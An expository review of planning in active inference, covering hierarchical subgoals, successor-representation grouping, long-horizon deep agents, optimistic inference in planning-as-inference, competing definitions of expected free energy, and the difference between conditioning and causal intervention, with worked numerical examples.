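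When a plan has more steps, the agent first runs its model forward to find how likely it is to be in each state at each time. It calculates the temporary rewards, then works backward from the last step, adding the reward it expects afterwards to each action's reward. It uses the totals to adjust its policy, then repeats the process because the new policy changes the rewards. A distant goal can so affect the first move without the agent storing a permanent value for every state along the way. Milosevic and colleagues compare the backward signal to a reward prediction error, the difference between expected and received reward, but they present no evidence that brains calculate it.

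Milosevic and colleagues prove that the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score shrinks at least in inverse proportion to the number of rounds. The proof assumes that the model stays fixed and that the step size of each adjustment is no larger than 2/(T(T + 1)), where T is the planning horizon. This limit falls from 1/45 for a horizon of 9 to 1/5,050 for a horizon of 100. They call the limit loose, meaning stricter than necessary, and their own simulations used step sizes about four times the limit for a horizon of 12 and 16 times for a horizon of 25.

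On a five-by-five grid with a graded preference for the far corner, their method achieved a lower G than either ordinary gradient descent or the same algorithm without the term for spreading visits. But the agent's planned visits stayed spread out over the grid, while the version without that term headed straight for the goal. If the aim is to reach the goal, a lower G is an advantage only if the agent's preferences specify how much wandering is acceptable.

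### When the agent's policy shapes its model

In every method so far, the agent plans with a model it takes as given. But an agent that learns its model learns it from experience, which its policy determines. If the agent wrongly believes that a door is locked and never tries it, nothing it observes will correct the belief, and its next plan will also avoid the door.

Milosevic and colleagues treat this as performative reinforcement learning, in which the agent's policy changes the world that the agent plans for. The agent acts for several episodes, refits its model to what it observed, improves its policy using the new model, and acts again. They prove that if small changes in the policy cause only small changes in the model and the rewards, this loop has a fixed point, which is a policy that the next round would leave unchanged.

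The result guarantees very little. The update multiplies the current probability of each action, so an action with probability zero stays at zero. Any policy that always takes the same action in a given state is therefore a fixed point, including the policy of never trying the door. Milosevic and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the loop converges or that the resulting model would be accurate.

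Milosevic and colleagues tested the loop on a slippery ten-by-ten grid where one square was hard to tell from its neighbours. The agents had no preferred outcomes, so their only reason to move was to learn. After 2,500 steps, the researchers measured how far each agent's learned transitions were from the real ones, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different).

| Method | Average error over five runs |
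|---|---|
| Milosevic and colleagues' method | 0.126 |
| Gradient descent on G | 0.248 |
| Standard active inference, 5 steps ahead | 0.252 |
| Standard active inference, 3 steps ahead | 0.345 |
| Reward only | 0.691 |

The comparison with the reward-only agent is uninformative because that agent had no reward to pursue and moved at random. The other rows suggest that planning further ahead helps an agent explore, since the best method planned 25 steps ahead and the standard agents planned only three or five. Gradient descent had the same objective as the best method but made less progress on it.

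Milosevic and colleagues think a proof of convergence may be possible if the agent can represent the true model, can infer its state exactly, and keeps visiting every state whatever its policy. In that case, its policy would affect only how soon it learned each transition. Epistemic value draws the agent towards places it has rarely been, which helps with the last condition but does not guarantee a minimum number of visits. An agent with a strong preference for a distant goal has even less reason to leave the route it already knows, so it could keep missing a shorter one.

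## Shortening the path with levels, subgoals and learned models

All the planners so far, whether they search forward or work backward, plan in the agent's smallest moves. A goal nine cells away takes nine decisions, and a university degree would take many thousands. A student choosing between two degrees thinks in years, and decides which bus to catch on the morning she needs it. An active inference agent can plan in a similar way if its model includes larger steps. The model can have several levels that run at different speeds, or it can learn to predict the result of many moves at once.

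### How three levels reach 400 steps

Suppose an agent has three levels. Each middle-level step lasts ten basic steps, and each top-level step lasts ten middle-level steps. At every level, the agent has five actions and looks four of that level's steps ahead.

| Level | Length of one step | How far ahead it looks | Sequences to evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 100 basic steps | 400 basic steps | 625 |
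| Middle | 10 basic steps | 40 basic steps | 625 |
| Bottom | 1 basic step | 4 basic steps | 625 |

The agent evaluates 1,875 sequences to look 400 basic steps ahead. A flat search over the same distance would have to evaluate a 280-digit number of sequences. The agent also replans along the way, 400 times at the bottom level, 40 times in the middle and four times at the top, for a total of only 277,500 sequences over the whole journey.

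The bottom level looks only four steps ahead, but its next subgoal may be ten steps away. If it prefers only the subgoal, it has no basis for choosing one first move over another, like the corridor agent whose goal lay beyond its horizon. The designer could make the bottom level look ten steps ahead, but it would then have to evaluate millions of sequences. Each larger step could instead span only four smaller ones, but three levels would then reach just 64 basic steps. A solution that takes less computation is for the higher level to supply a target for each step along the way, like the timetables of goals that Torresan and colleagues tested.

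The saving also depends on one of the top level's five actions leading towards the goal, and on the lower levels being able to carry it out.

### A slow level that sets goals for a faster one

In *Hierarchical Active Inference*, Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2018) describe how such levels could work together in the brain. In their model, one state at a slow level provides the context for a sequence of states at the faster level below. It can determine where the sequence starts, how its states follow one another, which of them the agent prefers, and how precise those preferences are. For example, while a diner's slow state remains "having dinner in a restaurant", the faster level moves through reading the menu, calling the waiter and ordering. The higher level uses information about progress from the level below to adjust the plan. At the lowest level, the preferences become set points for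 the muscles and organs, and reflexes can fulfil them.

Pezzulo and colleagues also divide each level into control, which concerns how to get something (a dessert, in their example), and motivation, which concerns whether it is worth getting.

| Level | Control | Motivation |
|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor | Food within reach invites grabbing | Hunger makes food attractive |
| Semantic (general rules) | In a restaurant, you ask a waiter | On a diet, an apple is better than cake |
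| Episodic (this occasion) | It is buffet day, so you can help yourself | It is your birthday, so you can have cake |

The two columns can change independently. A diner may learn that it is buffet day without wanting cake any more than before.

In this account, motivation affects control by setting the precision of the preferences that pass from one level to the next. Suppose hunger gives cake a preference of 0.8 and an apple 0.2, while the diet gives cake 0.1 and an apple 0.9. If the diner multiplies the two preferences for each food and rescales the results to sum to 1, cake gets 0.31. On a birthday, the diet might have only half its usual precision, so the diner takes the square root of the diet's two numbers before multiplying. Cake then gets 0.57, although the diner is no hungrier and the diet's rules haven't changed.

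Pezzulo and colleagues expect using a higher level to take more effort and time, because the agent has to make inferences with a more complex model. Someone with a plate of food in front of them can manage without it. A higher level is worth the effort when the quick response would interfere with something the agent wants later, such as when a dieter sees a dessert trolley.

### Keeping a goal in place

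A goal that takes years has to persist while the agent does many other things. Slow states help because each one lasts through many faster ones. Suppose a friend phones while the student is reading a chapter on statistics. Her fastest level switches to the conversation, but "passing statistics this term" is a state at a slower level, and a ten-minute call is too short to change it. When the call ends, that state still makes her prefer a finished chapter. If her model had only the fast level, she would need a reminder, such as the open book, to return to the chapter.

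Slow states do change when enough evidence builds up. Suppose the student is 95% sure she can pass, and a bad evening's work is twice as likely if she can't pass as if she can. One bad evening lowers her confidence to 90%, but five in a row lower it to 37%.

Pezzulo and colleagues suggest that this kind of confidence feeds back into motivation. Progress makes a goal seem more achievable, which raises the precision of the policies that lead to it and makes the agent pursue them more firmly. This could explain why it is often hard to start a task but also hard to abandon one that is going well, even when the reward is small. The same feedback could make people persist for too long, and the paper leaves open how the brain avoids both chasing unattainable goals and giving up too early. Habits can also persist for too long. If long practice makes a lower, faster level too precise, it stops responding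 to the slower levels above it, and the habit continues after its result has lost its value.

Basso (2013), in *Planning, prospective memory, and decision-making*, doubts that predictive processing can explain delayed intentions. Suppose the student means to post a letter on her way home. She has to remember the plan while thinking about other things, notice the postbox, and interrupt whatever she is doing. She may pass a red litter bin that looks a little like a postbox. Basso argues that in a predictive model this partial match would make her more likely to post the letter, when she should hold back. Basso also objects that these models produce responses locked in time to a stimulus, whereas many plans have to wait for the right moment.

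A simulation by Pezzulo and colleagues partly addresses the complaint about timing. In their "waiting game", a player has a low offer that may become a high one or disappear, and can accept at any of 16 trials. In one run, the simulated player waited until the offer became high at the tenth trial, then accepted it. In another, the offer disappeared at the fifth trial while the player waited. The player can therefore delay a response that was available from the start, but it has nothing else to do in the meantime and cannot mistake a low offer for a high one. The model also has only one level, so the simulation doesn't test whether slow states hold a goal in place.

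The litter bin is less of a problem for an agent that plans, because it scores "post the letter here" by what it expects to happen, and a letter in a bin won't arrive. If the agent is unsure what the red object is, looking closer has epistemic value. This reply works only if the agent's model treats bins and postboxes as different states. An agent that had simply learned to post letters into red objects would behave as Basso predicts.

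### Whether a distant goal specifies the steps towards it

Basso also objects to Andy Clark's description of planning as imagining a future goal as if it were already real and then inferring the intermediate states that lead to it. Basso argues that this works only when the task is well defined. People usually start with a vague image of what they want and refine it as they act. In one experiment, volunteers planning a route through a set of points changed their strategy along the way. In another, good performance was associated with flexibility in reconsidering the first strategy, but not with how much visual information people gathered.

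The objection applies directly to inductive planning, which already had trouble with a goal as vague as "have a good career".

In *Embodied Decisions and the Predictive Brain*, Burr takes up this challenge with the example of a hungry writer with a deadline. "Make lunch" could mean a quick sandwich or a meal so long that the writer never gets back to work. Burr considers Clark's suggestion that precision lets the brain switch between quick habits and careful planning, but doubts that this is enough to settle which actions to take. The main reply is that the goal doesn't have to specify the actions by itself, because the agent's body and surroundings rule out many of them.

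The body makes some actions easier than others, and people estimate the effort of reaching movements quickly and accurately. Starting an action also changes how difficult each option is. A lion chasing one gazelle would lose ground by switching to another, so it has a reason to continue. Lepora and Pezzulo built a model of choice in which the movement in progress influences the decision. It was faster and more accurate than models in which the decision comes before the action, and it fitted human data well. Urgency narrows the options further, because an agent running out of time will settle for weaker evidence. Feelings such as hunger make some options stand out, and an emotion can keep attention on a goal when something gets in the way.

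These constraints explain reaching and chasing well, because the options are in front of the agent and differ in effort. They explain much less about buying a house, one of Burr's examples of a distant goal, because sensitivity to effort doesn't help the buyer work out that they need to find a solicitor. Burr accepts that feelings can't account for every distant goal.

Culture is the most useful of Burr's constraints over long periods. Someone who has booked a holiday would lose money by staying at home, so the booking gives them a reason to pack and go to the airport. A house buyer can follow the order of steps that banks and lawyers have laid down, rather than working it out from an image of the finished purchase. But this helps only with goals that many people have pursued before. For less familiar goals, Burr discusses a proposal that agents imagine actions partly to find out whether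 they have overlooked an option. This might work, but an agent can calculate epistemic value only for policies that its model can already represent.

A simpler answer is that a distant goal in a hierarchical model only has to guide the choice of the next few states at its own level, and doesn't need to specify the small actions. The student can choose a degree because it leads towards the career she has in mind, and leave the courses and chapters until later. This fits the evidence that people start with a rough plan and fill in the details.

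However, the student's model must already include states such as "has a degree" and roughly correct predictions of what they lead to. If a designer has to supply these states, the designer has done much of the planning. A convincing answer to Basso therefore requires an agent that can learn its own larger steps.

### Finding a way through rooms

An earlier step in this direction is an agent that learns a map of rooms, although its designers chose in advance what each level would represent. In *Spatial and Temporal Hierarchy for Autonomous Navigation using Active Inference in Minigrid Environment* (2024), de Tinguy, Van de Maele and colleagues place the agent in simulated mazes of coloured rooms joined by passages with doors. It sees an area of seven by seven tiles, but cannot see behind itself or through walls.

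The agent's lowest level predicts what it will see after each movement and rules out paths that run into walls. The middle level builds a picture of the current room, usually within about three observations. The top level records which rooms connect. To reach a distant goal, the agent finds a route across this map of rooms, and the view on the way into the next room becomes the subgoal for the levels below.

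De Tinguy and colleagues tested whether the agent could find a single white tile in unfamiliar mazes of 9 to 20 rooms. They compared it with five reinforcement learning methods trained in the same environments.

| Agent | How it works | Found the tile |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical active inference | Three levels, new maze | 89% |
| C-BET | Plans with a model and estimates its uncertainty | 86% |
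| Random Network Distillation | Seeks novel states | 81% |
| Curiosity | Seeks information | 79% |
| Hierarchical active inference | Three levels, after exploring the maze first | 76% |
| DreamerV3 | Learns a model and practises in imagined futures | 72% |
| Count-based exploration | Seeks places it has visited least | 31% |

The agent also explored well when it had no goal. It saw at least 90% of the maze in 93% of runs with nine rooms and 81% of runs with 20 rooms, compared with 81% and 74% for C-BET. But none of the competitors was the same agent without its levels, so these results don't show how much the levels contributed.

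The agent succeeded less often when it had explored the maze beforehand, although the map made its successful runs quicker. In the nine-room mazes, 80% of these runs took less than three times the ideal number of steps. But the map was sometimes wrong about where the white tile was, and the agent headed for the wrong target about 35% of the time, compared with 29% without a map. Sometimes it failed to recognise a room and added it to the map a second time. It also kept to connections it knew, so it missed shortcuts between rooms. An error at the top level is serious because every level below then works towards the wrong place.

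### Learning which states belong together

Rangarajan and Rao let the agent work out the larger steps itself, and they compare it with a version that has only small ones. Their method starts from the successor representation, which Dayan introduced in 1993. This is a table, M, with a row and a column for every state. The entry M(s, s′) is the number of times the agent can expect to visit state s′ if it starts from state s, with later visits counting for less. A visit k steps ahead counts as γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. If T contains the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state in one step, then

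M = I + γT + γ²T² + … = (I − γT)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, which counts the agent's present state as a visit. An agent that doesn't know T can learn M by wandering about and correcting the table after each move.

If the agent in the corridor of ten cells moves left or right at random and γ is 0.95, it can expect 0.52 discounted visits to cell 10 when it starts from cell 1. The number is 0.58 from cell 2, 4.02 from cell 9 and 5.54 from cell 10. An agent that wants to be in cell 10 can therefore tell by looking one step ahead that cell 2 is better than cell 1. The hairpin corridor doesn't mislead the agent. The agent still has to walk the whole way round, so the number for cell 1 remains 0.52.

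To value a state, the agent multiplies each entry in that state's row of M by the corresponding state's one-step expected free energy, with the sign reversed so that higher is better, and adds up the results. If the goal moves to cell 4, the agent can keep M and use a different column, which an agent with a learned graded preference cannot do.

The agent then builds its larger steps as follows:

1. It wanders at random and estimates M.
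2. It groups the states into "macro states", using M as a measure of how closely they are connected. States in the same room usually end up together, because a wandering agent spends a long time in a room before it finds the door.
3. For each pair of neighbouring groups, it learns a "macro action", which is a rule for getting from anywhere in one group to an entry point of the other.
4. It learns a second, much smaller successor representation for the groups, and scores each group by adding up the scores of its states.
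5. To reach a goal, it repeatedly chooses the neighbouring group with the highest value and carries out the macro action that leads there. Once it is in the same group as the goal, it plans in small steps.

The designer still chooses the number of groups. Rangarajan and Rao tried the method on grids and on two physical control problems. In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine has to roll backwards to gain speed before it can climb a hill. In PointMaze, the agent pushes a small ball through a maze. The table compares versions with and without groups.

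| Task | States | Groups | With groups | Without groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winding path on a grid | 81 | 4 | Reliable after about 750 training episodes | Still failing after several thousand |
| Mountain Car | 100 | 6 | 8 decisions | 105 decisions |
| Small PointMaze | About 220 | 4 | 4 decisions | 135 decisions |
| Medium PointMaze | About 416 | 8 | 5 decisions | 839 decisions |
| Large PointMaze | About 736 | 12 | 6 decisions | Failed within 20,000 steps |

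The table counts decisions, not moves. One decision with groups can take the ball through an entire corridor, but the trained agent still made about 150 small moves to cross the small maze. Groups therefore reduce the number of decisions more than the number of moves. The count also excludes learning the macro actions, and training on the large maze took 25,000 episodes.

Changing the goal was a harder test of whether the agents had learned something general. Across the three mazes, the agent with groups reached all 16 goals without further learning, while the agent without groups reached seven. In a four-room grid, both versions found new goals immediately. A Q-learning agent had to retrain each time the goal moved.

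The version without groups fails over long distances because of the discount. At 0.95 per step, a reward keeps 54% of its value over 12 steps, 0.6% over 100 steps and 0.05% over 150. States far from the goal then have nearly equal values, so the agent can't tell which way to go. The corridor has a mild form of the same problem, since neighbouring cells differ in value by 1.52 at the goal end and by only 0.05 at the start. Groups avoid this because even the large maze has only 12 of them, so a reward is never discounted over many steps. The smaller table also takes less experience to learn. On the winding path, the agent had an accurate table for its groups while its table for individual squares was still poor.

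### When the larger steps leave out something important

Grouping states works only if the differences within a group don't matter for the goal. In another of Rangarajan and Rao's tasks, the agent has to pick up a key before it can unlock the goal. They gave the agent two states for each location, one with the key and one without. The agent formed five groups, and its plan included a detour to the key. If its states had recorded only the location, no grouping could have represented the need for a key, and the agent would have gone straight to a locked goal.

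Adding up the scores within a group can also hide a goal the agent could reach. Suppose a room contains a goal worth 100 and a trap worth −100 that the agent could easily walk around. The total is 0, so the room looks no better than an empty one. Rangarajan and Rao's grids each contained one reward and no traps, so this problem did not arise.

The grouping does preserve some information. In a grid with five rooms, Rangarajan and Rao made the agent's observations unreliable in one room on the shortest route. The agent went through that room when the noise was mild. Above a certain noise level, it chose a longer route through two other rooms, because the ambiguity of the individual squares in the noisy room had raised that room's overall expected free energy.

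Too much noise breaks up the groups. On the winding path, the agent still found sensible groups when 20% of its observations showed a neighbouring square instead of the true one. At 80%, the groups split into scattered pieces, and the agent got stuck by walls or went round in circles where two groups met. This may be partly because the agent has to settle on a single best guess about where it is each time it updates the table, even if it is very unsure. Rangarajan and Rao say the method still needs testing on larger problems with hidden states.

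These results answer part of Basso's objection, because the agent learns its own intermediate goals and fills in the small moves only when it needs them. But its goal is always an exact place, and it learns its larger steps by exploring the same world in which it will later plan. A student can't learn which stages several careers have in common by trying them at random.

### Predicting the whole horizon in one jump

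An agent can also train a neural network to predict distant results directly. *Deep Active Inference as Variational Policy Gradients* (2019) describes a network that estimates the total expected free energy that will follow from an action. The network learns by bootstrapping, using its estimate for the next step to improve its estimate for the current one. Once the network is trained, the agent can score an action without imagining the future step by step, so in principle the planning horizon could be very long or even infinite.

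Factories are a practical test of such methods because the effects of a decision can take a long time to appear. *Active Inference Meeting Energy-Efficient Control of Parallel and Identical Machines* (Taheri Yeganeh, Jafari and Matta, 2024) simulates a workstation where several machines take parts from a shared queue. Parts arrive at random, and machines sometimes break down. The agent can save energy by putting idle machines on standby, but restarting them takes time and power. The benefit of a decision may be spread over a few thousand steps, so predicting only the next observation gives the agent little basis for choosing an action.

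Researchers made two changes to an existing active inference agent. They trained its model to predict the result of repeating an action for a fixed number of steps, so a single prediction reaches further ahead. They also added a second network that learns the long-term value of each action from rewards. The agent chooses an action using a weighted average of the probabilities from the short-range planner and the long-range network. For example, if the planner gives standby a probability of 0.7, the long-range network gives it 0.2, and both have equal weight, the result is 0.45.

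Taheri Yeganeh and colleagues report that both changes helped. However, the long-range network learns only about reward, so the agent values information only if it expects to gain it soon. Predicting the result of repeating one action is also a poor guide when a good plan requires changing actions partway through.

Their later agent, described in *Deep Active Inference Agents for Delayed and Long-Horizon Environments* (Taheri Yeganeh, Jafari and Matta, 2025), is not restricted to repeated actions. It uses one network, the actor, to choose actions from observations. The agent's generative model takes the present state and a description of the actor, and predicts in one jump the state the agent will be in at the end of the horizon, which can be tens or hundreds of steps away. The agent then calculates the expected free energy of that predicted future. Instead of searching through possible plans,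 it takes a single gradient step, adjusting the actor's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the expected free energy.

Because the actor responds to each new observation, the agent predicts the results of a closed-loop policy rather than a fixed sequence of actions. Predicting in a single jump also avoids the errors that build up in a chain of predictions. Taheri Yeganeh and colleagues tested the agent in a simulated industrial setting with delayed effects and report that it controlled the system effectively without hand-designed rewards or a computationally intensive search.

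The jump has its own disadvantages. The model predicts only the end of the horizon, so if a queue of parts overflows at step 40 and clears by step 100, the agent will not foresee the overflow unless the final observation includes some record of it. The model also assumes a fixed actor throughout the horizon, although the agent keeps adjusting it. Finally, each gradient step can improve the current way of acting only slightly. Where the agent would have to do worse before doing better, as in the hairpin corridor, these small improvements may never lead it to the goal.

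## The difference between inferring success and causing it

Most of the planners described so far start from an action and predict where it leads. In planning as inference, the agent can instead assume that it reached its goal and infer which actions it probably took. It can do this with the same methods it uses to infer the present state of the world, which is much of the appeal.

Planning by assuming success has a drawback, because success usually has more than one explanation. If we hear that an investor became rich, we should raise our estimates of both their skill and their luck. That is reasonable when we are explaining someone else's past, but an agent planning its own future can only control how carefully it invests. If it assumes that it succeeded, it will infer that lucky events probably happened along the way, and may choose a plan that depends on them. Researchers call this optimistic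 inference.

### A gamble against a sure payment

Suppose an agent can choose between a gamble that yields +4 or −4 with equal chance and a certain reward of +1. The gamble is worth 0 on average, so the agent should choose the certain reward.

To plan by inference, the agent has to turn these rewards into probabilities. The usual method makes the probability of "success" proportional to e raised to the power of the reward. A win then has a weight of 54.6, a loss 0.02 and the sure payment 2.7. The gamble's average weight is 27.3, about ten times that of the payment. If the agent considered both options equally likely beforehand and then assumes success, it infers a probability of 0.91 that it took the gamble.

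The agent also infers, with probability 0.9997, that the gamble paid off. This belief adds 0.69 to the complexity term of the variational free energy, because the model gives the gamble even odds. But it raises the expected reward from 0 to almost 4, for a net score of 3.3.

| Score | Gamble | Sure payment | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0 | 1 | Payment |
| Log of the average exponential reward | 3.31 | 1 | Gamble |
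| Pragmatic value | −4.05 | −3.05 | Payment |
| Expected free energy, G (lower is better) | 3.36 | 3.05 | Payment |

The last two rows use the same weights, rescaled into a prior preference of 0.952 for winning, 0.047 for the payment and 0.0003 for losing. Expected free energy avoids the error because it takes the logarithm of each preference before averaging, which turns the tiny preference for losing into a large penalty. Optimistic inference averages first, so the large weight of a win dominates the average.

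G does give the gamble a bonus of 0.69 for the information in its result. The bonus is too small to matter here, but if the sure payment were only 0.5, the agent would prefer the gamble. It would then be overvaluing the information, without believing that it was likely to win.

Optimism does no harm when the agent makes a single choice and either succeeds or fails. If one route works 60% of the time and another 30%, assuming success makes the first route twice as probable as the second, which ranks them correctly. Optimism is more dangerous when goals are distant and rewards are graded, because there is more room for luck. Suppose a plan gives a reward of 8 if ten coin tosses in a row come up heads, and nothing otherwise. Its expected reward is less than 0.01, but the log of the average of its exponentiated reward is 1.36, so optimistic inference ranks it above a certain reward of 1.

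### Which kind of inference is planning?

*What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) shows that "planning as inference" refers to several different calculations, which all maximise the same expression apart from a term for the uncertainty (entropy) of actions and events. The paper then derives the version of this term that corresponds to planning.

| Type of inference | What it finds | Problem for planning |
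|---|---|---|
| Maximum a posteriori (MAP) | The single most probable combination of actions and events | Ignores how many ways a plan could succeed |
| Marginal MAP | The best fixed sequence of actions, averaged over events | Later actions can't respond to events |
| Marginal | A total over all actions and events | Gives a bonus for keeping actions random |
| Planning inference | The best closed-loop policy, averaged over events | Can still favour luck |

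For example, suppose one route reaches the goal through a single chain of events with a probability of 0.4, and another through ten different chains, each with a probability of 0.09. MAP inference chooses the first route because it contains the most probable chain, although the second succeeds 90% of the time.

If actions always have the same results, MAP, marginal MAP and planning inference give the same answer. Their answers differ more as the world becomes more random. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues tested this on 5,000 small artificial problems. In the most random ones, an approximate form of planning inference chose better actions than exact versions of the other types of inference. In the most predictable ones, exact MAP and marginal MAP did better than the approximation. They also tested their method on six sets of problems from a 2011 planning competition, and it clearly outperformed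 the most sophisticated competitor on the two sets with substantial randomness.

Planning inference alone does not remove the preference for the gamble. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues multiply all rewards by a number λ before taking the exponential, then divide by λ after taking the logarithm. At λ = 1, the gamble still scores 3.31. At λ = 0.1, it scores 0.78, so the payment scores higher. As λ approaches 0, the gamble's score approaches its expected reward. They describe any λ above 0 as risk-seeking.

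Sharper preferences therefore bring minimising expected free energy closer to maximising reward, but they make optimistic inference worse.

Another solution is to prevent the agent from revising its beliefs about how events follow from actions. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues describe one such method, by the computer scientist Sergey Levine, which requires the inferred transitions to match those in the model. The agent can then infer that it took the gamble, but not that it won, so the gamble scores 0 and the payment scores 1.

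### Where expected free energy comes from

Expected free energy handles the gamble correctly, but this does not explain why an agent should minimise it. Parr and Friston argued that an agent which minimises free energy must expect to keep doing so. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) reply that this argument requires a definition of free energy for outcomes that haven't happened yet, and that expected free energy isn't the most natural one.

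They look for a score that keeps two properties of variational free energy. It should compare the agent's belief after an observation with its model, and it should be an upper bound on surprise. They call the result the free energy of the future (FEF). It differs from G in one term:

FEF = E[ln q(s given o) − ln p(o, s)]

G = E[ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)]

Here E averages over the states and outcomes predicted under a policy, and p includes the agent's preferences. FEF uses what the agent would believe after seeing the outcome, while G uses what it believes beforehand. The difference between them is the epistemic value, which is the information the agent expects to gain. For the bird's young bush, FEF is 0.916 and G is 0.548, so the epistemic value is 0.368. The average surprise of the outcomes, measured against the bird's preferences, is also 0.916. G is lower than this surprise, so it is not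 an upper bound on it, and seeking more information moves G further below it.

Millidge and colleagues conclude that curiosity does not follow from minimising free energy in the future (FEF). G equals FEF minus expected information gain, so it includes curiosity by construction. They also say that an agent minimising FEF would explore as little as possible. That claim is too strong for the bird, which is indifferent to information because a gain in accuracy cancels the penalty for changing its beliefs.

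"Whence the Expected Free Energy?" proposes a third score, the free energy of the expected future, which measures how far the agent's predicted states and outcomes are from the ones it wants. Once an outcome arrives, this score becomes ordinary variational free energy, so an agent can use it for both perception and planning. The paper claims that the score produces the same exploration as G because it contains the same information term. But another term in the score can cancel that term's effect. Suppose a third bush has berries half the time, whatever the year. Visiting it teaches the bird nothing about the year, and its G is 0.916, much worse than the young bush's 0.548. The proposed score gives both bushes 0.223 because it doesn't penalise ambiguity.

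Even G has versions that are not equivalent. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024) trace some of the confusion to papers that use the same symbol for the probability of an outcome under the agent's model and for the agent's preference for that outcome. Champion and colleagues look for a single definition that produces four common formulas for G. One definition produces all four, but nobody has justified it, and it restricts what the agent can prefer. For example, the young bush never bears berries more than 90% of the time, so a preference of 0.95 for berries there would be incompatible with the bird's model. Another definition has a justification but produces only two of the formulas.

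A plan's score can depend on whether the agent measures risk over outcomes or over states. Suppose the bird has a preference of 0.875 for a wet year. At the young bush, this corresponds to a preference of 0.8 for berries. The bush scores 0.55, as before, if the bird measures risk over outcomes, but 0.74 if it measures risk over states.

### Adding curiosity to the model

Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, leave the definition of variational free energy alone and change the model instead. They add a preference for certain states and three "epistemic priors", which make some futures more probable in the model:

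- Plans become more probable if they could lead to many different states.
- States become more probable if the agent would get clear observations there.
- Combinations of states and outcomes become more probable if they would teach the agent about fixed features of its world, such as which arm of a maze holds the reward.

The variational free energy of this enlarged model equals the average G of the agent's plans, plus a complexity term and a constant. An earlier version, *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025), called this result the Expected Free Energy Theorem.

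The result shows that an agent can perceive and plan by minimising one kind of quantity, without a separate procedure for scoring policies. It applies to a version of G that measures risk over states, so it does not reconcile the different versions. It also does not explain why an agent should have epistemic priors. Nuijten and colleagues chose these priors because they produce G, so the assumption that Millidge and colleagues questioned is now in the model instead of the score. The priors are also unusual because they depend on beliefs the agent is still working out.

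Epistemic priors do make an agent seek useful information. In a T-maze where every move worked, agents with these priors visited the cue in all 200 episodes and always found the reward. Agents without them never visited the cue and found the reward about half the time. Nuijten and colleagues also tested a larger grid in which the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal while seeing only a three-by-three area. Agents with epistemic priors succeeded in 89% of episodes, as did agents with only the entropy correction from planning inference. Agents with neither succeeded in 4%. Seeking information made no difference to the success rate, probably because the agent could find the key and the door by moving around.

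Optimism can return in this formulation because the complexity penalty discourages beliefs that depart from the model but doesn't rule them out. If the agent can adjust its beliefs about the gamble while it plans, the gamble scores about −3.3 and the sure payment −1. Lower scores are better, so the agent gambles. If its beliefs have to match the model, the gamble scores only −0.69 and the agent takes the payment. The method can still work when luck is involved, and in this study it found the best outcome in every episode of the Reactivity Maze.

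A later paper, *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026), adds the entropy correction to the epistemic priors, because proper planning over closed-loop policies requires both. The correction cancels the bonus for random actions. Nuijten and de Vries present the correction as a remedy for optimistic inference, but it doesn't change the scores of the gamble and the payment at λ = 1, so the agent also needs a small λ or fixed beliefs about what follows from its actions.

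### Predicting from an action and predicting its effects

An agent with realistic beliefs about luck can still be wrong about what its actions cause. Suppose a student wants to know whether a first-year ski trip would improve her chance of graduating. Half the students at her university have secure funding. Of these, 80% go on the trip and 90% graduate. Of the others, 20% go on the trip and 30% graduate. The trip has no effect on anyone's studies.

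| | Goes on the trip | Stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| Share of these students with secure funding | 80% | 20% |
| Share of these students who graduate | 78% | 42% |
| Share who would graduate if everyone did this | 60% | 60% |

The second row shows what happens to the people who take the action, which is the result of conditioning on it. The third shows the result of intervening, which means setting the action regardless of people's usual reasons for choosing it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a notation for this difference, in which "do(trip)" stands for the intervention.

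If the student has a preference of 0.9 for graduating and uses the second row, G is 0.06 for the trip and 0.70 for staying at home, so the trip looks much better. With the third row, both options score 0.31, because the trip predicts a degree four years later but doesn't cause it.

Some cognitive scientists argue that active inference conflates inferring which sensations accompany an action with inferring which ones the action causes. They object that an agent can do the first without knowing which sensations would have occurred anyway. To choose well, they argue, the agent has to represent its own action as coming from outside the system it is predicting.

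One reply is that policies already act as interventions in the planning models. In the model Parr and Friston describe, choosing an action selects that action's transition matrix but doesn't change the agent's beliefs about the starting state. A student who plans this way doesn't become more confident about her funding just because she is considering the trip.

Writing the effects of actions as conditional probabilities is not necessarily a mistake. Huber argues in *Intervening is Conditioning* that the probabilities after an intervention can count as conditional probabilities of a certain kind. *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (2013) extends interventions to rules that choose an action in response to an observation, so they also cover closed-loop policies.

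In *Distributional Active Inference*, Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2026) go further and rewrite the theory in Pearl's notation. They treat the agent's goal, too, as an intervention on its future observations. This cuts the link between those observations and the latent states, so the agent can't infer anything about the states from having achieved its goal. An action's score is then just the average log preference for its results. That avoids the error with the gamble, but it also removes epistemic value, so the young bush's score no longer includes the value of what it would reveal about the year.

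These replies show that active inference can represent interventions, but they don't guarantee that the agent has the right numbers in its transition matrices. If the student fills in her matrices from the university's records without including funding as a latent state, the matrix for the trip will contain 78% and the matrix for staying at home 42%. If she includes funding, both matrices will contain 90% for students who have it and 30% for those who don't, and she will see that the trip makes no difference.

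Even complete records may not show what causes what. If the trip introduced students to sponsors, and as a result 80% of those who went obtained secure funding, compared with 20% of those who stayed at home, the figures would be the same, but the trip really would raise her chance of a degree to 78%. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008) points out that two causal models can assign the same probability to every combination of events and still predict different effects from an intervention. The university could find out whether the trip helps by choosing at random who goes, but it would have to wait four years for the results.

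Inferring actions from success can mislead the student even if her causal model is correct. Suppose she knows that funding affects both the trip and the degree, and that the trip does not affect the degree. She assumes that she graduated and infers whether she went on the trip. Graduating makes it more likely that she had funding, which makes it more likely that she went. She infers that she went with probability 0.65, although going would not help her graduate. To avoid this mistake, she has to remove the link from funding to the trip before she plans, because she is now choosing whether to go.

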